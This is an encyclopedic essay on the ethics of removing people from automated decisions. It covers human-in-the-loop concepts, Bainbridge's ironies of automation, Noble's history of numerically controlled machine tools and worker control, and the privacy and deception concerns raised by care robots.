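# The ethics of taking people out of automated decisions in computing and robotics

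## What it means to take a person out of a decision loop

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make or carry out decisions that a person would otherwise make. Examples range from heating controllers to software that screens benefit claims, cars that steer themselves and weapons that select targets. Engineers, philosophers, lawyers and researchers who study work have written about its ethics. They disagree about when it is right to hand over a decision, what a person who stays involved can actually do, and who gains or loses. Much of their shared vocabulary comes from control engineering and can be introduced with a simple machine.

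A decision loop is a repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action, acts and observes the result. A household thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature the resident has set, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Before thermostats, someone in the house felt cold, put coal on the fire and noticed whether the room warmed up. The thermostat took over all of these steps, and the resident now only chooses the temperature.

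Suppose a thermostat displayed a request whenever the room cooled and did nothing until the resident pressed a button. The resident would be *in* the loop, because a person must approve each action. With an ordinary thermostat, a resident who is at home is *on* the loop, because they watch and can intervene. If the resident goes away for two weeks, the thermostat keeps heating the house and the resident is *out* of the loop, because no person can act before the effect occurs. The ordinary thermostat and its program are the same whether the resident is home or away, and only the resident's ability to intervene changes.

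Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified robotic weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop, if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of it. That qualification applies well beyond war. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, wrote that oversight fails when the operator is "merely a rubber stamp".

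Engineers have a finer scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. It runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 the human has a restricted time to veto; at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. A person at level 6 is on the loop in any useful sense only if that time is long enough to find out what is happening, form a view and act on it.

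### Four functions, and which of them the person keeps

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each one separately and to a different degree. Describing a person as in or out of the loop leaves out these differences because it treats the decision as a single event. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They started from the observation that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it.

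This division shows how a person can control the final action but very little of what leads up to it. Suppose software gathers a grant applicant's records, turns them into a score and recommends a refusal, and an official then decides whether to sign the refusal letter. No letter goes out without a human signature, so the official is in the loop by the definition above. But the official sees only the records that the software fetched, and nothing on the screen shows if a payslip is missing. The official sees the analysis only as a score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that when software has learned its scoring from data, even an expert will typically not know which pattern produced the score.

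Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave a harsher example in a talk that appears in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*. A drone's software classifies a gathering as a meeting of terrorists, but the operator thinks it is a wedding. The operator may have the power to override the machine, which means replacing its recommendation or action with their own decision. To use that power, the operator needs independent information about the gathering and some protection if the decision turns out badly. "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong," Ito said. That risk gives people a reason to go along with the machine even when they doubt it. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

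A person who goes along with the system can also be blamed. Ito described a driver who supervises a self-driving car on a boring road and cannot realistically keep paying attention, but is still responsible when it crashes. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

The four functions are more useful as a checklist than as a theory of behaviour. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with a fellow critic, Kaber, that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that their predictions often differ from real-life observations. A designer can still use the list to ask which functions a person has lost, and whether the remaining ones are useful on their own.

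### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the remaining functions may be of little use. It is mainly about process plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by for trouble, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

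Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to eliminate them. The designer can automate only the tasks he or she can work out how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of whatever tasks remain. The two main ones are to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, to take over or call someone who can.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators used to maintain by running the process themselves. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. These physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the system fails. Because something is wrong with the plant at that point, it needs unusual actions, and the operator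 should be more skilled and less busy than average.

Diagnosis suffers in the same way. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they learn what they need for diagnosis only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator also needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one. An operator who responds to an alarm at a plant that has been running itself has no such picture and must act on minimal information.

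The operator's remaining task is to monitor the automatic system. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 that found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody must then notice if the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic system may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

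A deeper difficulty with supervision is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the owner of the plant installed it to decide faster than the operator and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the owner thought inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, whose skills their successors could not be expected to have. From this she drew her last irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the largest investment in training the human.

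The paper is a review and an argument, with few measurements. Some of the experiments she cited conflict with her argument. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that automation helps most when the human is heavily loaded. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical, rather than having operators do everything themselves. She also wanted failures of automatic systems to be obvious. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought an automatic response essential, whatever it cost. If engineers could not supply a reliable one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, likewise says in its design standard that users cannot stay aware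 of a system passively, and tells designers to give them meaningful tasks at every level of automation.

The ironies apply less to machines that can stop safely. Nobody worries that lift passengers can no longer work a lift by hand, because a lift that stops between floors is a nuisance but seldom a disaster. Bainbridge allowed for this by saying that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Something or someone has to keep flying an aircraft that is in the air, so the loss of skill matters a great deal there.

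### When a reviewer reduces errors

The most common response to worries about automation is to have a person check the output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautioned that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and puts them right, but also reverses a share *f* of the correct ones by mistake. After review, two kinds of error remain: the machine errors that the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and the new errors that the reviewer made, *f*(1 − *e*). Their sum is smaller than *e* only if

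*c* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*).

To reduce errors overall, the reviewer must correct more decisions than he or she spoils. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, a machine might get 10% wrong and a reviewer might catch 60% of those errors.

| | No review | Reviewer with *f* = 5% | Reviewer with *f* = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 45 | 72 |
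| Total errors | 100 | 85 | 112 |

The break-even point is *f* = 60/900, or about 6.7%. If two reviewers catch the same errors, one who wrongly reverses one in twenty correct decisions improves the system, while one who wrongly reverses one in twelve makes it worse. This is because there are nine correct decisions for every wrong one, so the reviewer has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

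The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time and the reviewer still catches 60% of its errors, the break-even value of *f* drops to about 0.6%. In a thousand decisions, the reviewer corrects six of the machine's ten errors, so review makes the results worse overall if the reviewer spoils more than six of the 990 decisions the machine got right.

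Bainbridge's argument implies that an operator who has watched a mostly correct system for a long time will probably catch fewer of its mistakes, which lowers *c*. If *c* falls from 60% to 30% while *f* stays at 5%, the total in the example rises from 85 errors to 115. Automation bias can push both rates towards zero. If they reach zero, the reviewer approves all 100 of the system's errors and adds none. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) discusses 2022 work by Ben Green, who argued from the empirical evidence that policies of human oversight generally fail to fix the flaws of controversial government algorithms. He also argued that such policies lend those algorithms legitimacy and shield vendors and agencies from accountability.

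Counting errors treats all mistakes as equal, and they seldom are. In the case with 112 errors, the reviewer caught 60 mistakes and made 72. If the 60 were families wrongly refused money for rent and the 72 were small overpayments, most people would want the reviewer to stay. The formula can account for this if each side is multiplied by the average harm of its kind of error. In this example, review then reduces total harm if a caught mistake would have done more than 1.2 times the harm of a new one. But the formula does not determine who should bear the harm. An agency that saves money by making more wrongful refusals shifts the loss to applicants, and a total does not show that. The formula also leaves out any duty to explain decisions. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may be owed an explanation from a person who can answer questions about it, whether or not that person makes fewer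 errors than the machine.

### Three meanings of "human-centred"

Designers who want to avoid these problems often describe their work as human-centred, meaning that it starts from people's needs and interests. There is disagreement about which people and which interests it should start from. "Human" can refer to the user of a system, the worker whose job it changes, or the society in which people use it.

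The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) gives the best-known account of the first kind in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He objected to Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it has only one dimension, so any increase in automation means less human control. He proposed treating the two as separate axes, so that a design can be high on both. His examples are a phone camera and a lift. The camera sets focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user previews the picture, chooses when to take it, and can touch the screen to move the focus. The lift does the work once done by an attendant, but it gives passengers buttons and a floor display, and gives firefighters an override.

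Shneiderman worked the idea out most fully for pain relief after surgery. A bag that drips a fixed amount of morphine has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that chooses doses from body sensors is more automated, but the patient still has little say, and the sensors cannot assess how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes to release a dose gives the patient more control, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. In the design Shneiderman preferred, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but software chooses a suitable dose and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

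Not every task belongs in that corner of the diagram. Airbags and pacemakers must act too fast for human control, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. Shneiderman also warned of the dangers of both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of the first was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor and was not described in the user manual. Pilots were not trained to switch it off. To guard against the second, an interlock prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers contact with the ground.

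Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control can coexist is convincing for the camera and the thermostat, but it depends on what "control" means. The patient with the trigger decides when to ask for relief but doesn't control the dose. The resident sets the temperature but never touches the boiler. In each case the person chooses the goal and the machine carries out the steps, which works well as long as the steps go well and the person can see the result. This arrangement helps Bainbridge's operator much less, because the operator must take over when the steps go badly. Shneiderman acknowledged that deskilling and the difficulty of staying vigilant remained open questions. He also left objective measures of control to future work, and without them nobody can say how much human control a given design provides.

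His framework barely covers the lift attendant. The automatic lift is a success for passengers, but it ended the attendant's job. A design centred on the worker would start with the job's skill, pay and interest, and with how much say the worker has over the change. The history of such design begins with disputes over machine tools. Bainbridge touched on the worker's side when she wrote about deskilling, in which workers lose a skill, or the need for it, because a machine takes over the work that exercised it. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought pure monitoring was among the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible", and noticed that deskilled workers held out for high pay as the last sign of a status their work no longer justified. She also cited a preliminary Dutch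 study in which operators of more controllable processes reported less stress and better health. The study was correlational, so it cannot show that control was the cause.

Some people affected by a system are neither its users nor its workers. Ito mentioned the risk scores that American courts use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, and analyses that found them biased against dark-skinned people. A judge might find such a score clear, quick and easy to set aside, and a designer who studied only the judge's needs could be pleased with the result. The defendant never uses the software, so a designer who wants to see the defendant's interest has to look at what surrounds the tool, including its socioeconomic context, which is the income, work, ownership and power relations in which people use it.

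Official language often mixes the three meanings. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI call for systems that "empower human beings" and for oversight by a human in the loop, on the loop or "in command". They also call for technical robustness that takes account of the social environment. An agency could meet the demand to empower people by empowering only its own staff, and do nothing for the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "human-centred" among the good-will slogans of AI policy and warns that those with power will resist restrictions.

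### Reasons for and against removal

The simplest reason people give for taking a person out of a decision is accuracy. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, keeping the person means that someone suffers an avoidable mistake. Speed can make removal unavoidable, as with an airbag that must open before the driver could decide anything. A program also applies the same rule to every case, while a tired official might not, though the program will apply a bad rule just as consistently. Cost and access are also reasons, since a machine that works without a specialist may serve people who would otherwise not see one.

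One reason to keep a person in the loop is to judge context. Human Rights Watch gave the example of telling a frightened civilian from an attacker, which it believes requires an understanding of human intentions. A machine's choice may also cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Those who want to close this "responsibility gap" ask for meaningful human control, which is effective and not merely formal. The argument from dignity is that another person should consider some decisions about a person's life or liberty, however accurate the alternative. Automation can also reduce contestability, because people can't easily challenge a decision and have it changed when no official can explain it or has the authority to alter it. Workers may lose the skills they would need to take over when the machine fails. Finally, automation can shift power from the many clerks, nurses and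 operators who used to exercise some discretion to the few people who own the system and set its rules.

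## Machine tools and the machinists they replaced

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe or a milling machine, that cuts a piece of metal to the required shape, size and finish. Before the 1950s machinists usually operated these tools by hand, with cranks, levers and handles. They read the drawing, chose the order and speed of the cuts, watched and listened to the cutter, measured the piece and corrected the next cut. After the Second World War engineers found two very different ways to automate these decisions. American industry adopted one and dropped the other, and historians still disagree about why.

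Machine tools were harder to automate than car production. A car maker needs huge numbers of the same part, so it can afford a machine that does only one job. Machine tools mostly make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic one has to switch easily between them. The tracer machines of the 1930s and 1940s partly solved this problem. A stylus followed the outline of a template while the cutter copied its movements, but a part with several surfaces needed several templates, which somebody had to make, swap and store. Wartime work on aiming guns then gave engineers motors that could position a cutter precisely in response to an electrical signal. The engineers still needed a way to get the instructions for a part onto a tape.

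### Two ways of making the tape

General Electric (GE), the Gisholt company in Wisconsin and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part as usual while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat the cuts, so it could make copies with nobody at the handles. Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, a history of industrial control technology in Britain, adds that an editor could remove the machinist's pauses for measuring.

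Numerical control began with John Parsons, whose Michigan company made helicopter rotor blades. He was using punched-card equipment to calculate points along the curve of a blade template, and realised the same numbers could steer the cutting machine directly. In 1949 he sold the idea to the US Air Force and hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at MIT to do most of the research. The laboratory demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

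With this method nobody has to make a first part by hand. A programmer starts from the engineering drawing and describes the part mathematically. The programmer then works out the path the cutter must follow, along as many as five axes of movement, and breaks it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. The machine's controller reads the coordinates and fills in the movement between them. In principle the operator only has to load the metal, press a button and unload the finished piece.

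Both systems took the machinist out of the loop for the repeated cuts, but they differed in whose decisions went onto the tape. In record-playback, a machinist chose the speed, depth and number of cuts at the machine, while in numerical control a programmer chose them in an office. The programmer might never have cut metal, and few of the MIT engineers had. Erik Christensen, who studied British workplaces in 1968, found that machinists kept both their old pay scale and control of the whole process only on the six machines that used record-playback and on those that operators set up with a plugboard.

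### Noble's argument about control

The historian David Noble thought this difference helped decide which system survived. He made the argument in *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) and then at length in his book *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011). He held that people with power choose among several workable designs, and that their choices reflect their interests and their view of the world. He was arguing against the belief that technology develops along a single path and that society has to adapt to it.

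Part of Noble's evidence is that the US military spent at least $62 million between 1949 and 1959 on developing numerical control and getting it into industry. Up to 1953, Giddings and Lewis was the only machine-tool builder interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force ordered numerically controlled machines instead of the tracer machines it had planned to stockpile, although the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. It put 105 of the new machines into its contractors' factories and paid for installation, maintenance and training. The builders now had customers who hardly needed to think about price, and Noble argued that this gave them no reason to design a cheaper machine for anyone else.

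The Air Force also pushed for a standard programming language, APT, that could direct a cutter along five axes. APT needed a large computer and programmers with mathematical training. Staff at many aircraft plants resisted the change because they already had simpler languages that worked. Senior managers imposed APT anyway because they wanted Air Force contracts that covered their costs. Small firms that couldn't afford APT couldn't get the military work. Record-playback would have suited them, since it required no programmers or computers, and according to Noble it was as accurate as numerical control, to a thousandth of an inch. But they never had the chance to buy it. Giddings and Lewis bought Gisholt and shelved its system, while GE showed its own to potential customers, met little enthusiasm and never really marketed it.

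Noble also presents evidence about motive. Machinists controlled the speed of their machines and had long held output below what the machines could do, a practice managers called "pacing". They did this to keep some time for themselves, to make the work last when they feared layoffs, and to protect piece rates that a manager might cut if they produced too much. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in GE's history, and the company's engineers secretly began their automation project soon afterwards. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback told them, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A GE consulting engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left control of speed and output with the machinist while numerical control gave it to management, and asked why management shouldn't have it.

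A company that has paid for a machine has an interest in how fast it runs, and slow work can raise prices for customers. But Noble distinguishes technology that lets people make more in an hour from technology that gets more out of them by weakening their resistance. The two can look identical in a company's accounts, but a machinist who can no longer slow the machine may have lost the only available protection against a rate cut or an exhausting pace. In that case, some of the company's gain comes from making the machinist worse off.

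Noble also doubted that numerical control paid for itself. He reported that companies justified purchases with optimistic forecasts and rarely checked them later, and that some buyers went bankrupt after believing salesmen who played down the cost of programming. He admitted that reliable figures were hard to get. The lack of figures weakens his own case too, because without them nobody can show that managers gave up profit to gain control.

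### What happened on the shop floor

Managers hoped that numerical control would let them put low-paid, unskilled operators on the machines. Many tried it, but most soon changed their minds. Cutters wear down, rough castings vary in size, and metal that bends slightly under a clamp springs back when the operator releases it. Someone had to notice these things and correct for them, or the machine would produce scrap. Some companies gave the work to their most skilled people and paid them a premium, but kept the lower job grade on paper in case the skill later became unnecessary.

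Operators were therefore on the loop, with a dial that let them override the programmed cutting speed. Noble found shops where every dial was set to 70% or 80%. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130% of the intended speed, so an operator who turned the dial to 70% ran the machine at 91% of the intended speed. Others locked the dials, but operators needed them to make usable parts.

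By the late 1970s, newer machines with computer numerical control (CNC) stored their programs in a small computer, where an operator could edit them on the spot. Noble compared how two factories used these machines. GE's plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, Norway, had roughly the same number of workers, similar products and the same types of CNC machine. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could change a program, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when no programmer was there, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, the operators learned programming and routinely rewrote programs for safety, quality or convenience, and one programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best". A programmer approved each corrected version before it went into the library.

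Kongsberg's workers owed their control at least partly to their union, which in 1971 hired the Norwegian Computing Center to study the new systems for it, without the employers. The union won a right to take part in decisions about technology and created the post of data shop steward, who examined each proposed system for features that could measure individual workers. Noble said that all the new systems had them. He also acknowledged that Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway. His comparison covers two plants and includes no production figures, so it can't show which arrangement was more productive, but it does show that operators of the same kind of machine can have very different amounts of control.

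Lynn had tried something similar. In an experimental area of the plant, machinists worked without foremen or a punch clock, scheduled their own parts and received some training in programming. Noble reported that morale improved and that absenteeism, staff turnover and scrap all fell. The company ended the experiment after a few years, saying that the union wanted to extend the scheme, along with the participants' bonus, and that this would cost too much. A union official who had been a shop steward in the experiment said the company was losing control over the workforce and ended it for that reason. Both explanations may be true. Noble gave no figures for the improvement, and people in a closely watched trial may work better partly because of the attention.

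### The case against Noble

Noble himself conceded that the Air Force wanted complicated parts that required the cutter to move along four or five axes, which was beyond both manual machining and record-playback. Hamilton added that a recording multiplies the machinist's mistakes along with the machinist's skill. An engineer testing a new turbine might need dozens of prototype blades, and one error could be expensive and dangerous. Designers were also starting to derive such shapes from mathematical theory, and it makes little sense to have a person cut a curve by hand for a machine to record when a formula for the curve already exists.

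These reasons can explain the Air Force's choice without any wish to weaken machinists. They explain less well why record-playback also disappeared from simpler work, but that could have a more ordinary explanation than Noble's too. Once the Air Force had paid to develop one system, builders had little to gain from selling and servicing a second. Small firms never saw record-playback, so nobody can say whether they would have bought it.

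Hamilton considered Noble's analysis biased towards proving his thesis, and objected that it relied largely on interviews with shop-floor workers. The objection about shop-floor workers doesn't fit the 1979 essay, which bases its history of record-playback on trade journals and interviews with engineers and sales staff at GE and Gisholt. A more serious problem is that these interviews show that some engineers and customers valued managerial control, but not that the outcome would have been different if they hadn't. The Air Force's files might have helped, but Noble reported that vital records no longer existed when he began.

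Four British companies developed automatic controls for machine tools in the mid-1950s, one of them using record-playback. British managers also had to deal with skilled machinists and strong unions, yet the expected market did not appear and the companies abandoned these early projects. Hamilton put most of the blame on the conservatism of the machine-tool builders. Britain is a rough test, but whatever the cause, a desire for control was not enough to sell the machines in a country where no air force was buying them by the hundred.

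James Fallows reviewed *Forces of Production* in 1984 for The New York Review of Books. In a later exchange there, he called it a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated". He admired the history but was not convinced that automation almost inevitably oppresses and deskills workers, which he took to be the book's implication. The criticism fits Noble's rhetoric better than his findings, since Noble had reported in 1979 that the deskilling of operators had mostly not happened as planned.

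The exchange began with a letter from B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, a Michigan company. Kuttner said the typical user of numerical control was a job shop, a small firm that makes parts to order, rather than an aerospace giant. Over half the firms in the tool and die trade had fewer than ten employees. Numerical control suited their usual batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, which were too small to justify a special machine and too large for hand work. He had never seen a shop switch to numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought the machinist gained by planning the cut as well as making it.

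Kuttner claimed, based on a trade association's estimate, that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops. Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines, leaving no more than about 40% for smaller plants. He agreed that small shops' share was growing as prices fell. Kuttner's description may well be right for those shops, but it dates from three decades after the Air Force made its choice and does little to explain why. It even supports Noble's general point, because the technology turns out not to require the division between programmer and operator found at Lynn.

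Later research on machinists is similarly mixed. *An Evaluation of hypermedia information systems support for CNC machinists* (Butcher, 2003), written for a doctorate sponsored by Rolls-Royce, reviews much of it. A 1969 comparison by Hazlehurst and colleagues found that numerical control required less manual dexterity than conventional machining but more perception and abstract thinking, and left the operator fewer decisions. On that evidence, a job can become both mentally harder and less autonomous, a combination that the word "deskilling" does not capture. Zicklin's 1987 data showed that numerical control affected the level and mix of skills in a factory, but did not support the idea that it generally lowers skill. Kelley (1990) found that American machinists did their own programming mainly in small, informal firms, as Kuttner had said, while large bureaucratic firms divided the work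 more. In Dutch case studies, by contrast, CNC machinists were overqualified for their jobs and had lost influence over the product.

### What a workforce can lose

Suppose a company moves a 60-year-old machinist to a numerically controlled machine at the same pay, and the machinist likes the lighter work. A designer who interviewed this machinist would find a satisfied user. But the interview could miss some of the most important effects, which fall on machinists as a group and may take years to appear.

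Bainbridge observed that plant operators lose skill through lack of practice. A trade can also lose its skill when employers stop training replacements, even if no individual's skill declines. Managers often defended numerical control by pointing out that the last generation of skilled machinists was about to retire. Noble asked why, in that case, companies had shortened or abolished their apprenticeships. The loss of skill would fall on young people who never had the chance to learn and on any employer who later needed someone to correct a bad program.

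Machinists also have bargaining power as a group, because a strike can stop a factory if nobody else can make the parts. With the instructions on a standard tape, a manager has a better chance of running the job with other operators or sending it to another plant. The Air Force liked APT partly because it made programs interchangeable among contractors around the country, in case of enemy attack. That would also help an employer during a strike. Machinists who have never been on strike still benefit from wages and rules that the possibility of a strike helped to secure, so it isn't enough to check that nobody's pay changed on the day the new machine arrived.

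When machinists know things about the process, such as how a casting will spring or what a worn cutter sounds like, managers have to consult them. In this respect, record-playback looks less generous to workers than Noble's account suggests. It kept a machinist in charge of the first part, but the company kept the tape and could keep using it after the machinist left. Hamilton notes that the marketing brochures called the system a "skill multiplier", and a company that can multiply one machinist's skill needs fewer machinists.

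None of this proves that a company should keep its existing machines. A long apprenticeship protects the people who complete it but shuts out others. During the war, GE had replaced some machinists with women and less skilled apprentices, who presumably wanted the jobs. Cheaper parts also benefit everyone who buys products made with them. Britain's Trades Union Congress weighed these considerations in 1956 and decided not to oppose automation, which it regarded as inevitable and a possible source of better living standards and more leisure. It asked for safeguards against ruthless use by employers. But such safeguards mostly determine how to share the gains from a machine after someone else has designed it. In the 1970s, some engineers and trade unionists began to ask for a say in the design.

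### The Lucas Plan and the Manchester lathe

Lucas Aerospace was a British manufacturer of aircraft components that depended heavily on military orders and was cutting jobs. In 1976 its shop stewards, the workers' elected union representatives, published an alternative corporate plan. They had asked employees what they could make that people needed, using their existing skills and equipment. The plan listed about 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney machines and a vehicle that could run on both road and rail. One group of proposals, for remote manipulators in dangerous places, bears directly on automation. These devices would reproduce a skilled person's movements at a distance, leaving that person in control. The plan showed that a workforce could produce serious technical proposals, but management rejected it and the stewards had no power to make the company adopt it.

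Mike Cooley, a design engineer and union activist at Lucas, was one of the plan's leading figures. His book *Architect or Bee?* (1980) takes its title from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect imagines a building before making it. Cooley complained that modern systems had one group imagine the work and another carry it out, and that computers were now doing to engineers and draughtsmen what numerical control had done to machinists. He did not want to go back to hand tools. He was interested in alternatives such as a form of programming in which a machinist works controls linked to an image on a screen, and the computer turns the simulated cuts into a program. This would keep the machinist's judgement, as record-playback did, and produce a program that could be edited before anyone cut metal.

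Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST), reached a similar position from his own research. From about 1968 he and his colleagues had written software for designing control systems. The program displayed the consequences of a choice on a screen and left the engineer to decide what to try next, instead of calculating the best design from a set of criteria. In the 1980s he led a project to do the same for machinists by developing a computer-controlled lathe system whose operators would not be subordinate to the machine. The operator was to plan the cuts at the lathe with the computer's help, try them on the first piece, change whatever was wrong and then let the machine make the rest of the batch.

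Rosenbrock brought both engineers and social scientists into the project, and the two groups found it hard to work together. The engineers wanted to know, before the lathe was built, which features would make it better to work with. The social scientists were used to studying jobs people already did, and could say much more about what was wrong with an existing machine than about what to put in a new one. The underlying disagreement was about when the social scientists' knowledge should enter the design. Paul Kidd, an engineer who wrote about such lathes, described three options, which Butcher summarises. A company can automate whatever it can and leave the rest to workers, apply ergonomics and job design to operators' tasks, or let social considerations shape the technology along with technical and economic ones. The UMIST project attempted the last of these, for which there was no established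 method.

The group built a prototype, but it did not become a standard industrial product. From 1986, a European project with British, Danish and West German partners developed the ideas further. The Danish team worked on an electronic sketchpad through which designers and machinists could exchange drawings. There remained little evidence that such systems worked better in production. Kidd described a computer system that would support a machinist's perception, reasoning and discretion, but Butcher objected that Kidd had presented only a concept, without evidence. There is better evidence for the more general claim that operators' knowledge is worth using. Jackson and Wall (1991) found that CNC machines stood idle less over time as operators learned to prevent faults.

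Noble thought the approach failed to spread because the politics had changed. In his 2010 preface, he recalled that the labour movement of the mid-1970s had been energetic and open to alternative technology, but that recession and growing corporate power had ended this by the time he finished his book. In his view, a worker-centred machine cannot shift power and will last only where power has already shifted. Kongsberg fits this account, since its union was strong before the operators began editing programs. But a literature review by Pagell and Barber (2000) listed unionisation among the influences that make deskilled CNC work more likely, and good labour relations among those that favour skilled work. A union that defends narrow job grades may make it harder for an operator to take on programming.

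Companies also had practical reasons not to adopt skilled production. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Schultz-Wild, who studied German factories and favoured skilled production, predicted in 1992 that it would not become widespread, because reorganising a company is risky and skilled workers were becoming scarce. The scarcity reinforces itself, because a company that has stopped training machinists can't easily buy a machine that depends on them. Ordinary CNC controls also came to offer some of what Rosenbrock wanted. Schultz-Wild found in 1993 that programming on the shop floor had increased since the 1980s and was most widely accepted in Germany. Operators in those factories could write and correct their own programs on commercial machines unless managers locked the controls.

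## Care and companion robots

Care robots help to look after people who are old, ill or disabled. Some do physical work, such as lifting a person out of bed. Social robots talk, gesture or respond to touch, and care homes use them for company, exercise sessions and games. The machine tools of the 1950s took decisions away from the people who worked with them. A care robot can take decisions away from care workers and also from the person receiving care.

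A hypothetical social robot, with features borrowed from several real products, works in a home with thirty residents. It tells them when to take their tablets, watches at night for anyone who falls or leaves their bed, and chats with people who want to talk.

Residents used to make some of the decisions that this robot now makes. A resident who managed her own tablets could take one late or skip it without telling anyone. She could also choose whether to mention that she had been up four times in the night. Now the robot decides when she should take a tablet, records whether she took it and alerts staff when she gets up.

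Other decisions belonged to staff. On a night round, a care worker chose which doors to open and judged at a glance whether someone was in pain, confused or simply awake. With the robot, software first selects who needs checking, and the worker responds to its alerts. The worker still decides what to do on arrival, but is out of the loop for any fall the software misses, because nothing tells them to go and look. Staff also used to notice which residents had had no visitors that week and sit with them for ten minutes. If the robot is already chatting with a resident, staff may not think to do this.

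### Harms to the resident

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 248 publications found in early 2023. The researchers sorted the ethical points by whether they concern people receiving care, care providers, or society and the health system. Most of their categories were about the people receiving care. They warned that much of this literature consists of hopes and fears with little evidence behind them.

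Care robots raise privacy concerns because a camera that can detect a fall also records a resident undressing or crying. People can usually tell when a care worker is looking at them, but a robot's cameras need not be where its eyes are. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) explain in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that the philosopher John Danaher considers this kind of concealment the most serious form of robot deception. If a robot closes its eyes while a camera elsewhere keeps recording, a resident may relax and expose something she wanted to hide, whereas painted eyes on a robot with no camera would at worst make her too cautious. Berzuk and colleagues think Danaher worries too little about robots that seem more capable than they are. A resident who believes that a robot understands chest pain might tell the robot about hers instead of calling a nurse.

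A companion robot can deceive people about affection. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that a robot cannot care about anyone, that people want others to really care about them, and that people have a duty to see the world as it is. They concluded that a companion robot could succeed only by deceiving its user. Noel and Amanda Sharkey added that treating a robotic baby or animal as if it were alive would injure old people's dignity. Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley replied that nobody checks whether a nurse's feelings match their kind behaviour, and that patients mainly need the behaviour to be reliable.

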